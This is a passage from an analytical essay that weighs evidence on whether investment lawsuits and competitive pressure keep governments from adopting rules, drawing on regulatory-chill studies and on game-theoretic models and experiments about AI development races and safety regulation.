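*Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2023) covers 809 such cases filed between 1987 and 2017. The researchers could identify a specific disputed rule in 371 of them. Many of the others concerned broken contracts or covert dealings, and some claimants kept the details confidential. The researchers then checked what had happened to each rule by 2018. Governments had abandoned the rule in 88 of the 371 cases (23.7%) and had made no change in the company's favor in 167. There was no conclusive evidence for the other 116.

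Readers can estimate how far off this 24% rate might be. It would be 55% if governments had dropped all 116 unclear rules. It may also be too high, because "abandoned" covers any change in the company's favor, whatever the reason, and the most common reason was that the rule expired. A single Argentine emergency law from 2002, which lapsed in 2018, accounts for 32 of the filings. If all 32 are among the 88 counted as abandoned, the share without them is about 17%, though Moehlecke and colleagues report that their results hold up without the Argentine cases. Governments also drop rules that nobody has sued over, so the 24% alone cannot show that the lawsuits caused governments to drop these rules.

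States abandoned the disputed rule in 20 of the 98 cases they won, even though they owed the company nothing. Moehlecke and colleagues think supply chains explain this. A multinational that dislikes a rule can cut back its operations, which hurts the local firms that sell to it or buy parts from it. They estimate that filing a suit substantially reduces a country's trade in such intermediate goods and services, especially in the industry of the company that sued. If they are right, governments were responding more to the prospect of lost business than to the arbitrators, which would make these cases similar to competition between jurisdictions to host companies. The statistical evidence for the loss of trade is strong, but the evidence that this loss made governments drop their rules is only descriptive, and some of the 20 rules may simply have expired.

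They acknowledge in a footnote that they miss any rule that a government changed during negotiations before the company formally filed. A rule that a ministry never proposed because it expected a suit could not have been among the 371 either.

### Rules that nobody made

In *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, Berge and Berger looked for missing rules by counting the rules that countries adopted. If lawsuits chill regulation, a country should adopt fewer environmental rules while a suit against it is pending, and perhaps also in the year after it loses one. They compared 855 suits, 133 of which challenged an environmental measure, with a United Nations database of environmental laws, policies and regulations. The data cover 112 countries from 1990 to 2017. They tested whether the number of new environmental acts in a country each year changed with its pending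 or lost suits, controlling for population, income, democracy, pollution and the general growth in environmental law.

Across all the countries together, more pending suits did not go with fewer new rules. The result changed when Berge and Berger let the effect depend on the quality of a country's bureaucracy, which they scored on an index from about −2 to 2. In countries above roughly 1.5, among them Canada, Germany and the United States, more pending suits went with fewer new rules. In countries up to about 0.5, which include Mexico, Turkey and states with much weaker bureaucracies, more suits went with more rules. Berge and Berger call this "regulatory heating". An average close to zero can therefore hide opposite effects in different countries.

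They suggest that a capable ministry hears about a lawsuit, asks its lawyers to check similar proposals and slows down while they do so. They think this pause may be good government. A badly coordinated ministry may never learn of the suit, which would explain why it carried on as before but not why it sped up. They also consider defiance, where a government convinced that it has done nothing wrong does more of the same. Causation may also run the other way, since a government that regulates more gives companies more to sue about. Their model includes the previous year's count of rules, which deals with only part of this problem.

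The finding for capable states is fragile too. It depends on using the logarithm of the number of acts, which treats an increase from 5 to 10 as equal to one from 50 to 100. Rerunning the analysis on the plain count did not reproduce the original results.

All of this comes from a draft. In the abstract of the published version, *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?*, Berge and Berger (2021) report a stronger negative relationship between suits and regulation in states with capable bureaucracies than in others. That wording is also consistent with states with less capable bureaucracies regulating slightly less after a suit. The claim that the relationship depends on bureaucratic capacity is therefore better supported than the draft's findings of "heating" and no overall chill, and anyone citing those findings should say they come from the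 draft.

Another limitation of counting acts is that every act counts the same, so the count measures how often governments regulate but not how much protection people get. If fear of a lawsuit leads officials to reduce a strict ban to a labeling requirement, the database still gains one new act.

It also misses some kinds of chill. Berge and Berger distinguish three: anticipatory chill, in which officials think about possible suits while drafting; a response to an actual threat or filing; and caution after a lost case. They had no comprehensive data on threats. They call anticipatory chill nearly impossible to analyze on this scale, since a researcher would need to know how regulators in dozens of countries had reasoned. Anticipatory chill is the investment lawyers' term for what political scientists call anticipated reactions.

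The method also cannot detect a constant effect. It compares each country with itself in other years, so that differences in record-keeping between countries don't distort the results. If fear of lawsuits prevented three rules a year in a country, every year, the loss would be part of that country's normal level and the comparison would miss it. Many people believe competition in AI is this kind of steady pressure. Unlike a lawsuit, it has no filing date, and there is no year without it to use for comparison.

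The sample adds to the difficulty because it contains only countries that companies had sued at least once. It would therefore omit the most complete form of regulatory chill, in which a government fears lawsuits so much that it never adopts a rule a company would sue over.

### Asking the officials

For anticipatory chill, Berge and Berger recommend interviews or surveys. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott had already tried interviews in the Canadian province of Ontario. Between 2011 and 2014 they spoke to 51 policy insiders, most of them current or former officials in ministries responsible for the environment or trade, and they set out the main findings in IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*. (IISD is the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank.)

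One government lawyer reported reviewing one to four proposals a year for compliance with trade agreements, and singled out the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Chapter 11, as "the one that really bites." In another large province, officials said that a team of a dozen reviewed hundreds of measures a year. A former Ontario minister expected civil servants and lawyers to sort out trade concerns before a proposal reached him. A former adviser to the provincial cabinet said that an average minister would probably deny that trade law chills regulation, because the minister has never seen it happen, but that an honest government lawyer would say it does.

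This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on senior people's testimony, because the minister in this account would be honest but mistaken.

Van Harten and Scott also argue that early cases become public, but that governments then learn to vet proposals internally, which leaves the evidence in legal advice that outsiders don't see. One early case was a claim by Ethyl, an American chemical company, which surprised the Canadian government in the late 1990s. A former federal adviser recalled that it "really spooked officials". Public signs of chill could thus become rarer as internal vetting becomes more routine.

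The officials described a pressure that governments could resist. Ontario banned the cosmetic use of chemical pesticides in 2008 despite the threat of a suit, which several interviewees attributed to political commitment and overwhelming public support. Interviewees disagreed about whether a 15-million-dollar settlement was large. Some dismissed it as a "rounding error", while a former environment official said it was a lot for such a ministry. In another chapter on the same study, with the same title, Scott and Van Harten (2017) include the risk to individual officials' careers among the pressures, so a settlement that is trivial for a province could still have serious consequences for the person who drafted the rule.

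Van Harten and Scott think it "safe to conclude" that the system leads to regulatory chill. For Ontario, they have good evidence of a mechanism but less evidence of its effects. A province can review a rule without dropping it, and their summary gives no example of an environmental rule that Ontario dropped for fear of a suit. Motives are also unclear. A former federal policy expert described trade lawyers who used the agreements like a sledgehammer against other departments' proposals, largely because they believed in free trade. If those lawyers would have found another objection without the agreements, the agreements made little difference.

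Côté (2014), in *A Chilling Effect?*, also studied Canada and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Côté reasoned that if regulatory chill were real, the country's health, safety and environmental rules should have stagnated or weakened after companies challenged them, and senior regulators should have known about the challenges and taken them into account. Côté found little support for either expectation. Of the adopted changes published in the federal government's official gazette from 1998 to 2013, 36% tightened regulation and 58% were neutral. The growth in new rules slowed, but regulators attributed this to a drive for efficiency.

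Côté also tested, year by year, whether NAFTA suits were associated with the adoption of new rules. Suits were associated with a lower likelihood of new environmental rules in two of the fifteen years, 2002 and 2007, and with a higher likelihood of new health rules in 2013. Fifteen separate tests at the usual significance threshold should produce about one such result by chance, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

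In a later essay, *Is It Chilly Out There?* (2016), Côté reports that only 12% of the Canadian regulators surveyed knew of any threatened investment dispute, and 42% of those said it had not influenced them at all. That leaves at most about 7% whose work may have been affected by a dispute. Côté describes this as "weak empirical support" for the hypothesis.

Both pictures of Canada could be accurate. Côté mostly asked the people who write regulations, whereas Van Harten and Scott also asked the lawyers and trade officials who check them. A regulator may see that the legal department changed a proposal but never learn which treaty prompted the changes. Côté found that regulators generally could not tell the various trade agreements apart, and that those who worried about trade were mostly thinking of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The survey counts such a regulator as unaware of investment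 suits, even though in Ontario the same regulator's proposal might have been reviewed by a lawyer concerned mainly with those suits.

Côté's evidence on strictness does not prove that nothing held the rules back. Even if rules get stricter every year, they might have become stricter still without the lawsuits. Similarly, if governments adopted more AI rules in 2026 than in 2023, that would not settle whether competitive pressure prevented others.

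### Tobacco, where something like a list exists

Tobacco control comes closer than most fields to having a list of absent rules. Under a World Health Organization treaty, countries report whether they have adopted standard measures such as picture warnings and advertising bans. Researchers can use these reports to see which countries lack a measure that others have, and to track this over time.

Tobacco companies fought hardest over plain packaging, which removes branding from cigarette packs. Philip Morris challenged Australia's law under an investment treaty, and several countries brought complaints at the WTO. Berge and Berger recount how this affected New Zealand, which had been considering a similar law. Its government said openly in 2013 that it had to manage the legal risk, and it delayed the measure until 2016, after Australia had defeated Philip Morris. The rule was absent for those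 three years, but its text, the stated reason for the delay and the date the delay ended are all known.

New Zealand is one of the better cases for regulatory chill because it adopted the rule soon after the pressure eased. But the tobacco regulators Côté surveyed around the world were also waiting to learn whether plain packaging worked. Evidence about its effects on smoking was accumulating over the same years, so part of New Zealand's delay may have been ordinary caution.

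Regulators from both rich and poor countries told Côté that they were taking a "wait and see" approach, but they mostly had the WTO complaints in mind, not Philip Morris's suit. Côté therefore counted this as little support for chill from investment treaties, but allowed that the WTO cases might have a chilling effect of their own. Someone asking whether legal threats of any sort delay health rules would count the same interviews as evidence that they do. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about which pressure a delay should count as evidence of.

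According to *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, PoliSciData's summary of a study by Carolina Moehlecke, investment disputes significantly delayed two anti-smoking measures that companies had challenged but had no effect on related measures that they had not challenged. The unchallenged measures serve as a comparison, as East Chicago did in Crenson's study of Gary. Opinions about smoking, weak health ministries and general tobacco lobbying should have slowed both groups of measures, so they don't easily explain why only one group was delayed. Moehlecke and her later co-authors take the result to mean that regulatory chill is "bounded", which seems fair for tobacco.

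This design can still understate the effect. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, describes cross-border chill, in which a suit against one country delays rules in others. A company can profit from that delay even if it loses the suit. If the comparison countries are also holding back, they differ less from the country being sued, and the study finds less chill than there was.

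A researcher could make a similar list for AI by using the duties in the EU's AI Act and in American state laws as the standard measures and recording which governments lack each one. The list would include only rules that some government had already passed, so it would miss any rule that competitive pressure had stopped every government from adopting.

### Races to the bottom and getting stuck there

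Economists and political scientists have asked a parallel question about competition for investment, and much of their work looks for a race to the bottom. Eric Neumayer, whose definition Côté quotes, uses "regulatory chill" to describe countries that lower their environmental standards or fail to raise them because capital might leave. The failure to raise a standard is harder to detect because there is no change to observe.

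Gareth Porter's *Trade Competition and Pollution Standards* (1999) distinguishes a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their standards, from being "stuck at the bottom", in which competition keeps countries from raising standards that are already low. Porter saw no race to the bottom among rich countries with high standards, but he warned that industrializing countries with low standards could get stuck. A stuck country never repeals anything, so a search for weakened rules will not detect the effect of competition there.

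David Konisky tested for a race to the bottom in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007). He measured how vigorously American states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000, and whether each state's effort responded to that of neighboring and other states with which it competed for investment. In a race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its competitors should ease off when they do, because it could lose business to them, but a state that is already more lenient has no such reason to follow them, especially when they become stricter.

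Konisky found that states adjusted their enforcement in response to one another whether they had been stricter or more lenient than their competitors. That is hard to reconcile with a pure race to the bottom, and it suggests that pressure from other states can raise enforcement as well as lower it. It doesn't explain why states move together. They may be competing, or they may be copying what seems to work. Côté found much copying in Canada, where regulators tightened rules on vehicle emissions and transport safety to match American ones, and calls the pattern a race to the top.

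This test works because federal law had already given every state the same rules to enforce, so Konisky could count inspections and penalties under them. The method could not have shown whether competition had kept states from writing a statute of their own. If it had kept all of them from doing so, no state would have made a change for the others to respond to.

How a government acts once competitive pressure lifts is a better sign of whether that pressure was holding it back. If it wanted a rule but feared its competitors, it should adopt the rule fairly soon after they do, or after a higher authority imposes it on everyone, whereas a government that never wanted the rule has no reason to hurry. New Zealand's rule on cigarette packs fits the first pattern, though the country may also have been waiting for something else. The equivalent test for AI would be to watch how American lawmakers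 respond to a rule that China has already adopted, but it would work only if they knew about the Chinese rule and believed that Beijing enforces it.

### What a speech, a memo and a silence are worth

Some arithmetic shows how unequal the available kinds of evidence are. Every number in this example is invented, and only the method is real.

Suppose an AI safety bill has failed, and an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that competitive pressure blocked it. How far new evidence should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if pressure blocked the bill than if something else did.

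Suppose an opponent of the bill made the race argument in public. The chance of this might be 90% if competitive pressure was the obstacle, and 70% if the obstacle was a dislike of regulation or of compliance costs, because competition with China is a more respectable reason to give than not wanting to pay for audits. In 100 cases, split evenly between the two explanations, the investigator would hear the race argument 45 times where pressure was the obstacle and 35 times where it was not. Hearing the argument therefore raises the estimated probability that pressure was the obstacle from 50% to 45 out of 80, or 56%.

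Suppose instead that a leaked internal memo shows an official shelving the rule because of rivals. Few officials write such things down, and most of what they write stays private, so even if pressure was to blame, the investigator would find such a memo only 20% of the time. If pressure was not to blame, the investigator would find one, say, 2% of the time, since an official might still cite rivals as an excuse. The table shows the effect of each piece of evidence on its own, starting from a 50% chance that pressure was to blame.

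| What the investigator learns | Likelihood if competitive pressure blocked the bill | Likelihood if it did not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent made the race argument | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| A memo shelved the rule because of rivals | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| A search found no such memo | 80% | 98% | 45% |

The memo is much stronger evidence than the speech, although it is much less likely to turn up. The strength of each depends on the ratio of its likelihoods under the two hypotheses, which is ten to one for the memo and nine to seven for the speech. Nine speeches would move the estimate as far as one memo if the senators arrived at the argument independently, but nine that repeated the same briefing note would count as closer to one speech.

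Finding no memo barely changes the estimate, because the investigator did not expect to find one whether or not pressure was to blame. A more thorough search would make the absence of a memo more informative. With court-ordered access to the ministry's complete files, for example, the chance of finding a memo might rise to 80% if pressure was to blame and 8% if it was not. Finding a memo would still raise the estimate to 91%, but finding none would now lower it to 18%.

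The 70% is the assumed figure most worth measuring. If opponents who had other reasons for killing a bill made the race argument only 30% of the time, a single speech making that argument would raise the estimate to 75%. Researchers could roughly estimate the true figure by checking how often lobbyists warn about foreign competition in industries that face little of it.

For most failed AI bills, an investigator will find speeches about China but no memo. Using the numbers in the table, and treating the two pieces of evidence as independent, this combination raises the estimated probability that competitive pressure blocked the bill from 50% to only 51%.

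## What formal models predict about rivalry and rules

Researchers can seldom tell from documents why a rule is missing. Economists and computer scientists have instead built models that specify what rival developers stand to gain or lose and calculate how each would behave. These models can't explain why a particular bill passed or failed, but they can show whether the claim that rivalry blocks rules is coherent and what else must be true for it to hold.

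Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of AI competition in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows the competitor down. The model's results depend heavily on "enmity", meaning how much a competitor minds somebody else winning. With no enmity, a competitor cares only that the winner avoids disaster, so it has no reason to lower its safety level.

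### Careful and careless developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a race of this kind needs regulation. In their game, two developers work through W development steps toward a large prize, B. A developer that plays SAFE pays an extra cost and moves at speed 1. One that plays UNSAFE avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who tie share it. Each step also brings small earnings, which an unsafe developer loses if caught.

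Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate their best move. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

If the prize is close, it dwarfs the earnings from each step, and the algebra is short. Two safe developers each average B/2W per step. Two unsafe ones finish sooner but may lose everything, so each averages (1 − p) × sB/2W. Safety is better for the pair when

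p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe developer racing a safe one averages (1 − p) × sB/W, and the safe one gets almost nothing. Safe behavior is the likelier of the two to spread by copying if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires a higher risk:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows what happens on either side of each when the prize is worth 100 per step, ignoring the small earnings.

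| Risk of disaster | Both safe: each gets | One unsafe: it gets / its safe rival gets | Both unsafe: each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 120 / 0 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 / 0 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 / 0 | 7.5 |

At a risk of 0.6, each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 30 when they could have had 50. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone, where a safety rule helps. At 0.9, cutting corners against a safe rival has a lower expected payoff than being safe, so careful behavior spreads without a rule. At 0.2, both developers do better by racing. In the model, a rule that forced them to be safe would then be over-regulation, because it would lower each developer's payoff by 10.

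That meaning is narrow because the model measures welfare by the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which the racers share the damage from a disaster. This did not change the boundaries for a short race, but these versions still leave out harm to people outside it. Counting that harm would lower the first threshold. Few governments would accept a 30% chance of disaster in exchange for higher average earnings for developers.

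The second threshold depends on another odd assumption, that a safe developer gets none of the prize even when its reckless rival has ruined itself. If the safe developer got the prize in that case, the threshold would fall from 0.78 to about 0.54, and the dilemma zone would shrink by more than half. The model may therefore overestimate how often a race needs a rule.

The problem reverses when the prize is far away. Earnings from each step then matter most, and developers may stay careful even when the risk is so low that they would earn more by taking it. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, for instance by monitoring less.

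Adding teams to a short race widens the dilemma zone until there is no level of risk at which developers are careful without a rule. In this model, more competition makes developers less careful and strengthens the case for regulating them.

Later work by the same group looked for a way to avoid over-regulation. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that penalizing all unsafe behavior suppressed useful innovation where the risk was low. Penalizing only developers who promised to be safe and then broke the promise largely avoided this. Such a scheme falls somewhere between a commitment and a safety rule, since joining is voluntary but breaking the promise is penalized.

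### Does a larger field make a race more dangerous?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote a larger share of it to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

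When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions the "suicide region", but it also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment.

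A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached the opposite result about numbers. In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, x. Its expected payoff is

U = (1 − F) × w × π − F

Here F is the probability of a catastrophe, w is the player's chance of winning the contest and π is the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. The chance of winning is the player's xᵅ divided by the sum of all players' xᵅ, so a high α means a small technical lead usually decides the contest. F depends only on the loosest restraint any player chooses.

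If all N players are equally reckless, the benefit to one of them from becoming slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N². This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. With more players, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to change who wins, so Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case. This conclusion holds only if the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Under the model's equilibrium condition, if the prize is larger than that loss, adding a third player makes everyone more reckless.

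In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that the effect of adding labs depends on how danger changes with their number. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs, each lab races harder as others enter. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others enter, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

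The prediction that more firms means less safety therefore follows from particular assumptions about resources, prizes and the source of the danger. The number of frontier developers is also a poor measure of competitive pressure, since two evenly matched developers may compete harder than six would.

### Why a racing developer might want a rule

These models agree more about what happens once there are at least two racers. Each racer tends to take more risk than is best for the group, so a rule that binds all of them can make each better off. In the SAFE/UNSAFE game, compulsory safety raises each developer's payoff from 30 to 50 when the risk is 0.6, so both should want it. When the risk is 0.2, it cuts each payoff from 60 to 50, so both should oppose it. The competitive pressure is the same in both cases, so whether developers should support the rule depends on how dangerous the technology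 is, or in practice on how dangerous they believe it is.

Bueno de Mesquita concluded in an interview with UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Rivalry can therefore create demand for regulation as well as resistance to it, and counting only the resistance will overstate how much rivalry blocks safety rules.

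Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to research would extend the period to 69 months and cut that chance to 4.1%. Gan sets the limit to maximize the labs' joint payoff, ignoring everyone else's interests, so even purely selfish labs would gain from it as a group.

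The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that figure. The model therefore shows what a rule would change if labs raced this hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

A common rule also has to limit the labs' speed. If the government made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from an assumed 5%, but left the labs free to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan likewise criticizes the companies' September accord with President Trump for setting no limit on speed. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows every lab, because its rivals slow down only partway.

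In some conditions, developers might not need a legal limit at all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. A firm keeps going while the percentage gain in its profits from a little more development exceeds the added risk of disaster:

(rate of change of profit) / profit > λ

where λ is the rate at which disaster strikes and the firm treats its rival's technology as frozen. If the risk is low, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If it is high, the firm prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined, which fits the high-risk case, though saying so cost them nothing.

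When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the two sides of the inequality are equal. Both may race until disaster strikes if they learn this slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. A rule on inspection or disclosure might give firms in this position most of what they need. Better monitoring does not always help, though, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to delay stopping until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

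*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a less drastic form of restraint, in which the leading firm advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until either safety research or the rival firm catches up. Under some conditions, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

These predictions apply to rules that reach every competitor. If one competitor is abroad, a national rule looks more like one lab slowing down alone, and the models differ on what that achieves. In Polborn's model, a player more cautious than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger. In Gan's, each lab adds to the danger, so one lab's restraint still reduces the total. A legislator who calls an American rule pointless because China will build the same system anyway is assuming something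 close to Polborn's model. That may be right for a catastrophe that any single developer could cause, but it is wrong for harms that grow with the number of careless developers.

### Two countries

A small game with invented payoffs shows how much the outcome depends on what a country gets if it regulates alone. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to adopt a safety rule. If both regulate, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one regulates, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

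A country that expects its rival to regulate gets 4 by not regulating and 3 by regulating. If it expects its rival not to regulate, it gets 1 by not regulating and 0 by regulating. Neither country will therefore regulate, and each will end up with 1. Both could get 3 by regulating, but only under an agreement that each can enforce on the other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the usual argument for racing. The paper disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest given the dangers and the likelihood that its rival will respond by racing too.

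Now suppose that companies would lose too much money by leaving a large market. A country that regulates alone keeps most of its business and gets safer products, so its payoff is 2. Its rival, which does not regulate, attracts few companies and gets 2.5. Each country now does better by regulating, whether the other regulates (3 rather than 2.5) or not (2 rather than 1). Both therefore regulate, although they are still rivals and the payoffs when they act alike have not changed.

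Changing only one of the two numbers produces two further outcomes.

| A lone regulator gets | Its rival gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Neither regulates |
| 0 | 2.5 | Both or neither, depending on what each expects |
| 2 | 4 | One regulates and the other does not |
| 2 | 2.5 | Both regulate |

The race argument is often that China isn't going to stop, as Representative Brett Guthrie put it. In this game, what China will do is a reason against regulating only when a lone regulator gets 0 and its rival gets 2.5. In that case, a country should regulate if it thinks the chance that its rival will regulate is above two-thirds. With payoffs of 0 and 4, the country would refuse even if it were certain that China would regulate. With payoffs of 2 and 4, China's refusal is a reason for the country to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to describe the first situation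 when it notes that countries may face a trade-off between safety measures and AI progress, particularly if they think others are not adopting comparable measures. If so, a Chinese rule that American officials found credible would remove the obstacle to American regulation.

The prediction therefore depends on how much a country gains or loses by regulating alone. In the first version of the game, a country that regulates alone loses 1 compared with doing nothing. In the version that predicts both countries will regulate, it gains 1. Theory cannot supply the real number, which depends on how many companies would move or withhold products, how long the rule would delay domestic developers, and how much harm it would prevent at home while the rival remained unregulated. Those effects have to be measured.

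The answer will also differ from rule to rule. Companies can escape a rule on training more easily than one on sales, so a training rule is probably closer to the first version and a sales rule to the second. Two countries could therefore be deadlocked over one rule but free to adopt another. Companies that oppose a rule have an incentive to exaggerate how readily they would leave, so their warnings are a poor substitute for measurement.

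### Rules that lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that work in sequence. A general developer builds a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. In the simplest version, their joint revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. If β₀ is the safety level the general developer reaches, β₁ is the final level and the companies split the revenue evenly, their payoffs are

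general developer: ½β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25. The product reaches 0.5, and each earns about 0.19.

Suppose the government then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two companies were already achieving. The general developer can contribute nothing to safety and leave the specialist to provide all of it, as the law requires. Safety falls to 0.49, the general developer's payoff rises to about 0.25, and the specialist's drops almost to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire like this however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

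If the government requires 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Neither company would have made the extra effort based only on the other's promise, but the rule makes those promises enforceable. Laufer and colleagues calculate that both companies would be willing to pay for the rule.

A specialist could lobby against the first rule and for the second without contradicting itself. A researcher who coded its opposition to the first as opposition to safety would misclassify the company. Researchers could make the same mistake with limits on computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a market with few firms, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk of doom, so a firm in such a market could oppose a limit on safety grounds.

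The two companies in this example are partners rather than rivals, so a company's request for regulation doesn't prove that it faces competitive pressure. The example also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which removes much of the usual reason to resist a safety rule.

### Governments that make no decisions

Most of these models have no government that makes decisions. Laufer and colleagues impose their rule from outside, although they suggest that companies might seek it out. Gan likewise imposes the limit on research, and Han and colleagues fix the chance of an unsafe developer being caught. Because these models have no committees, votes or vetoes, nothing in them can block a rule that would benefit every company.

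Real companies might all want such a rule and still do little to get it passed, each hoping the others will pay for the lobbying. Laboratory experiments can test whether people race as the equations assume, but correcting the models' assumptions about behavior would not add the legislature they leave out.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, do make regulators players in the game. Users decide whether to trust AI, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to make and enforce those rules. A regulator that does its job earns this much more than one that does not:

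−c − x(1 − y)v

Here c is the cost of making rules, v is the cost of punishing an unsafe developer, x is the share of users who trust AI and y is the share of developers who comply. The result is always negative, so regulators do better by doing nothing, even though the calculation includes no rival country. A rule missing for this reason could easily look like one that competitive pressure had blocked.

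Alalawi and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to pay regulators a reward, r, for each unsafe developer they catch, which changes the difference to −c + x(1 − y)(r − v). This can work only while some developers are cheating, because the difference falls back to −c once all of them comply. The other relies on users who refuse to trust AI when its regulators have a bad reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding only if people use AI, so these users give them a reason to regulate, provided that regulating does not cost too much.

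The regulators in this model copy whichever peer is doing best, which describes competing audit firms better than Congress. The model could still be adapted to test the claim about rivalry by including in the regulator's payoff a loss for business that a rule drives to another country, then comparing the results with and without that loss. The size of the loss would have to come from data.

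## Experiments with players, legislators and the public

The race models assume that developers will take more risks when a rival might beat them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether real people do this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by paying volunteers to play a version of the SAFE/UNSAFE game. Other researchers have run experiments on state legislators and the public, whose choices more directly affect whether a rule gets made.

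### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

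Only players who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A player who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game. A player who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

The table gives the average number of points these rules produce in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

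| Maximum risk | Both always Safe: each gets | One Unsafe move against an always-safe rival: the mover gets | Both always Unsafe: each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But a player who makes a single Unsafe move against a careful rival wins the whole prize at little risk, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% hardly changes the value of that move.

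This may be why the experiment's main prediction failed. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis, and players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

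In the 10% version, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% version is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, the researchers added the 10% version later, with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of its players, against 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

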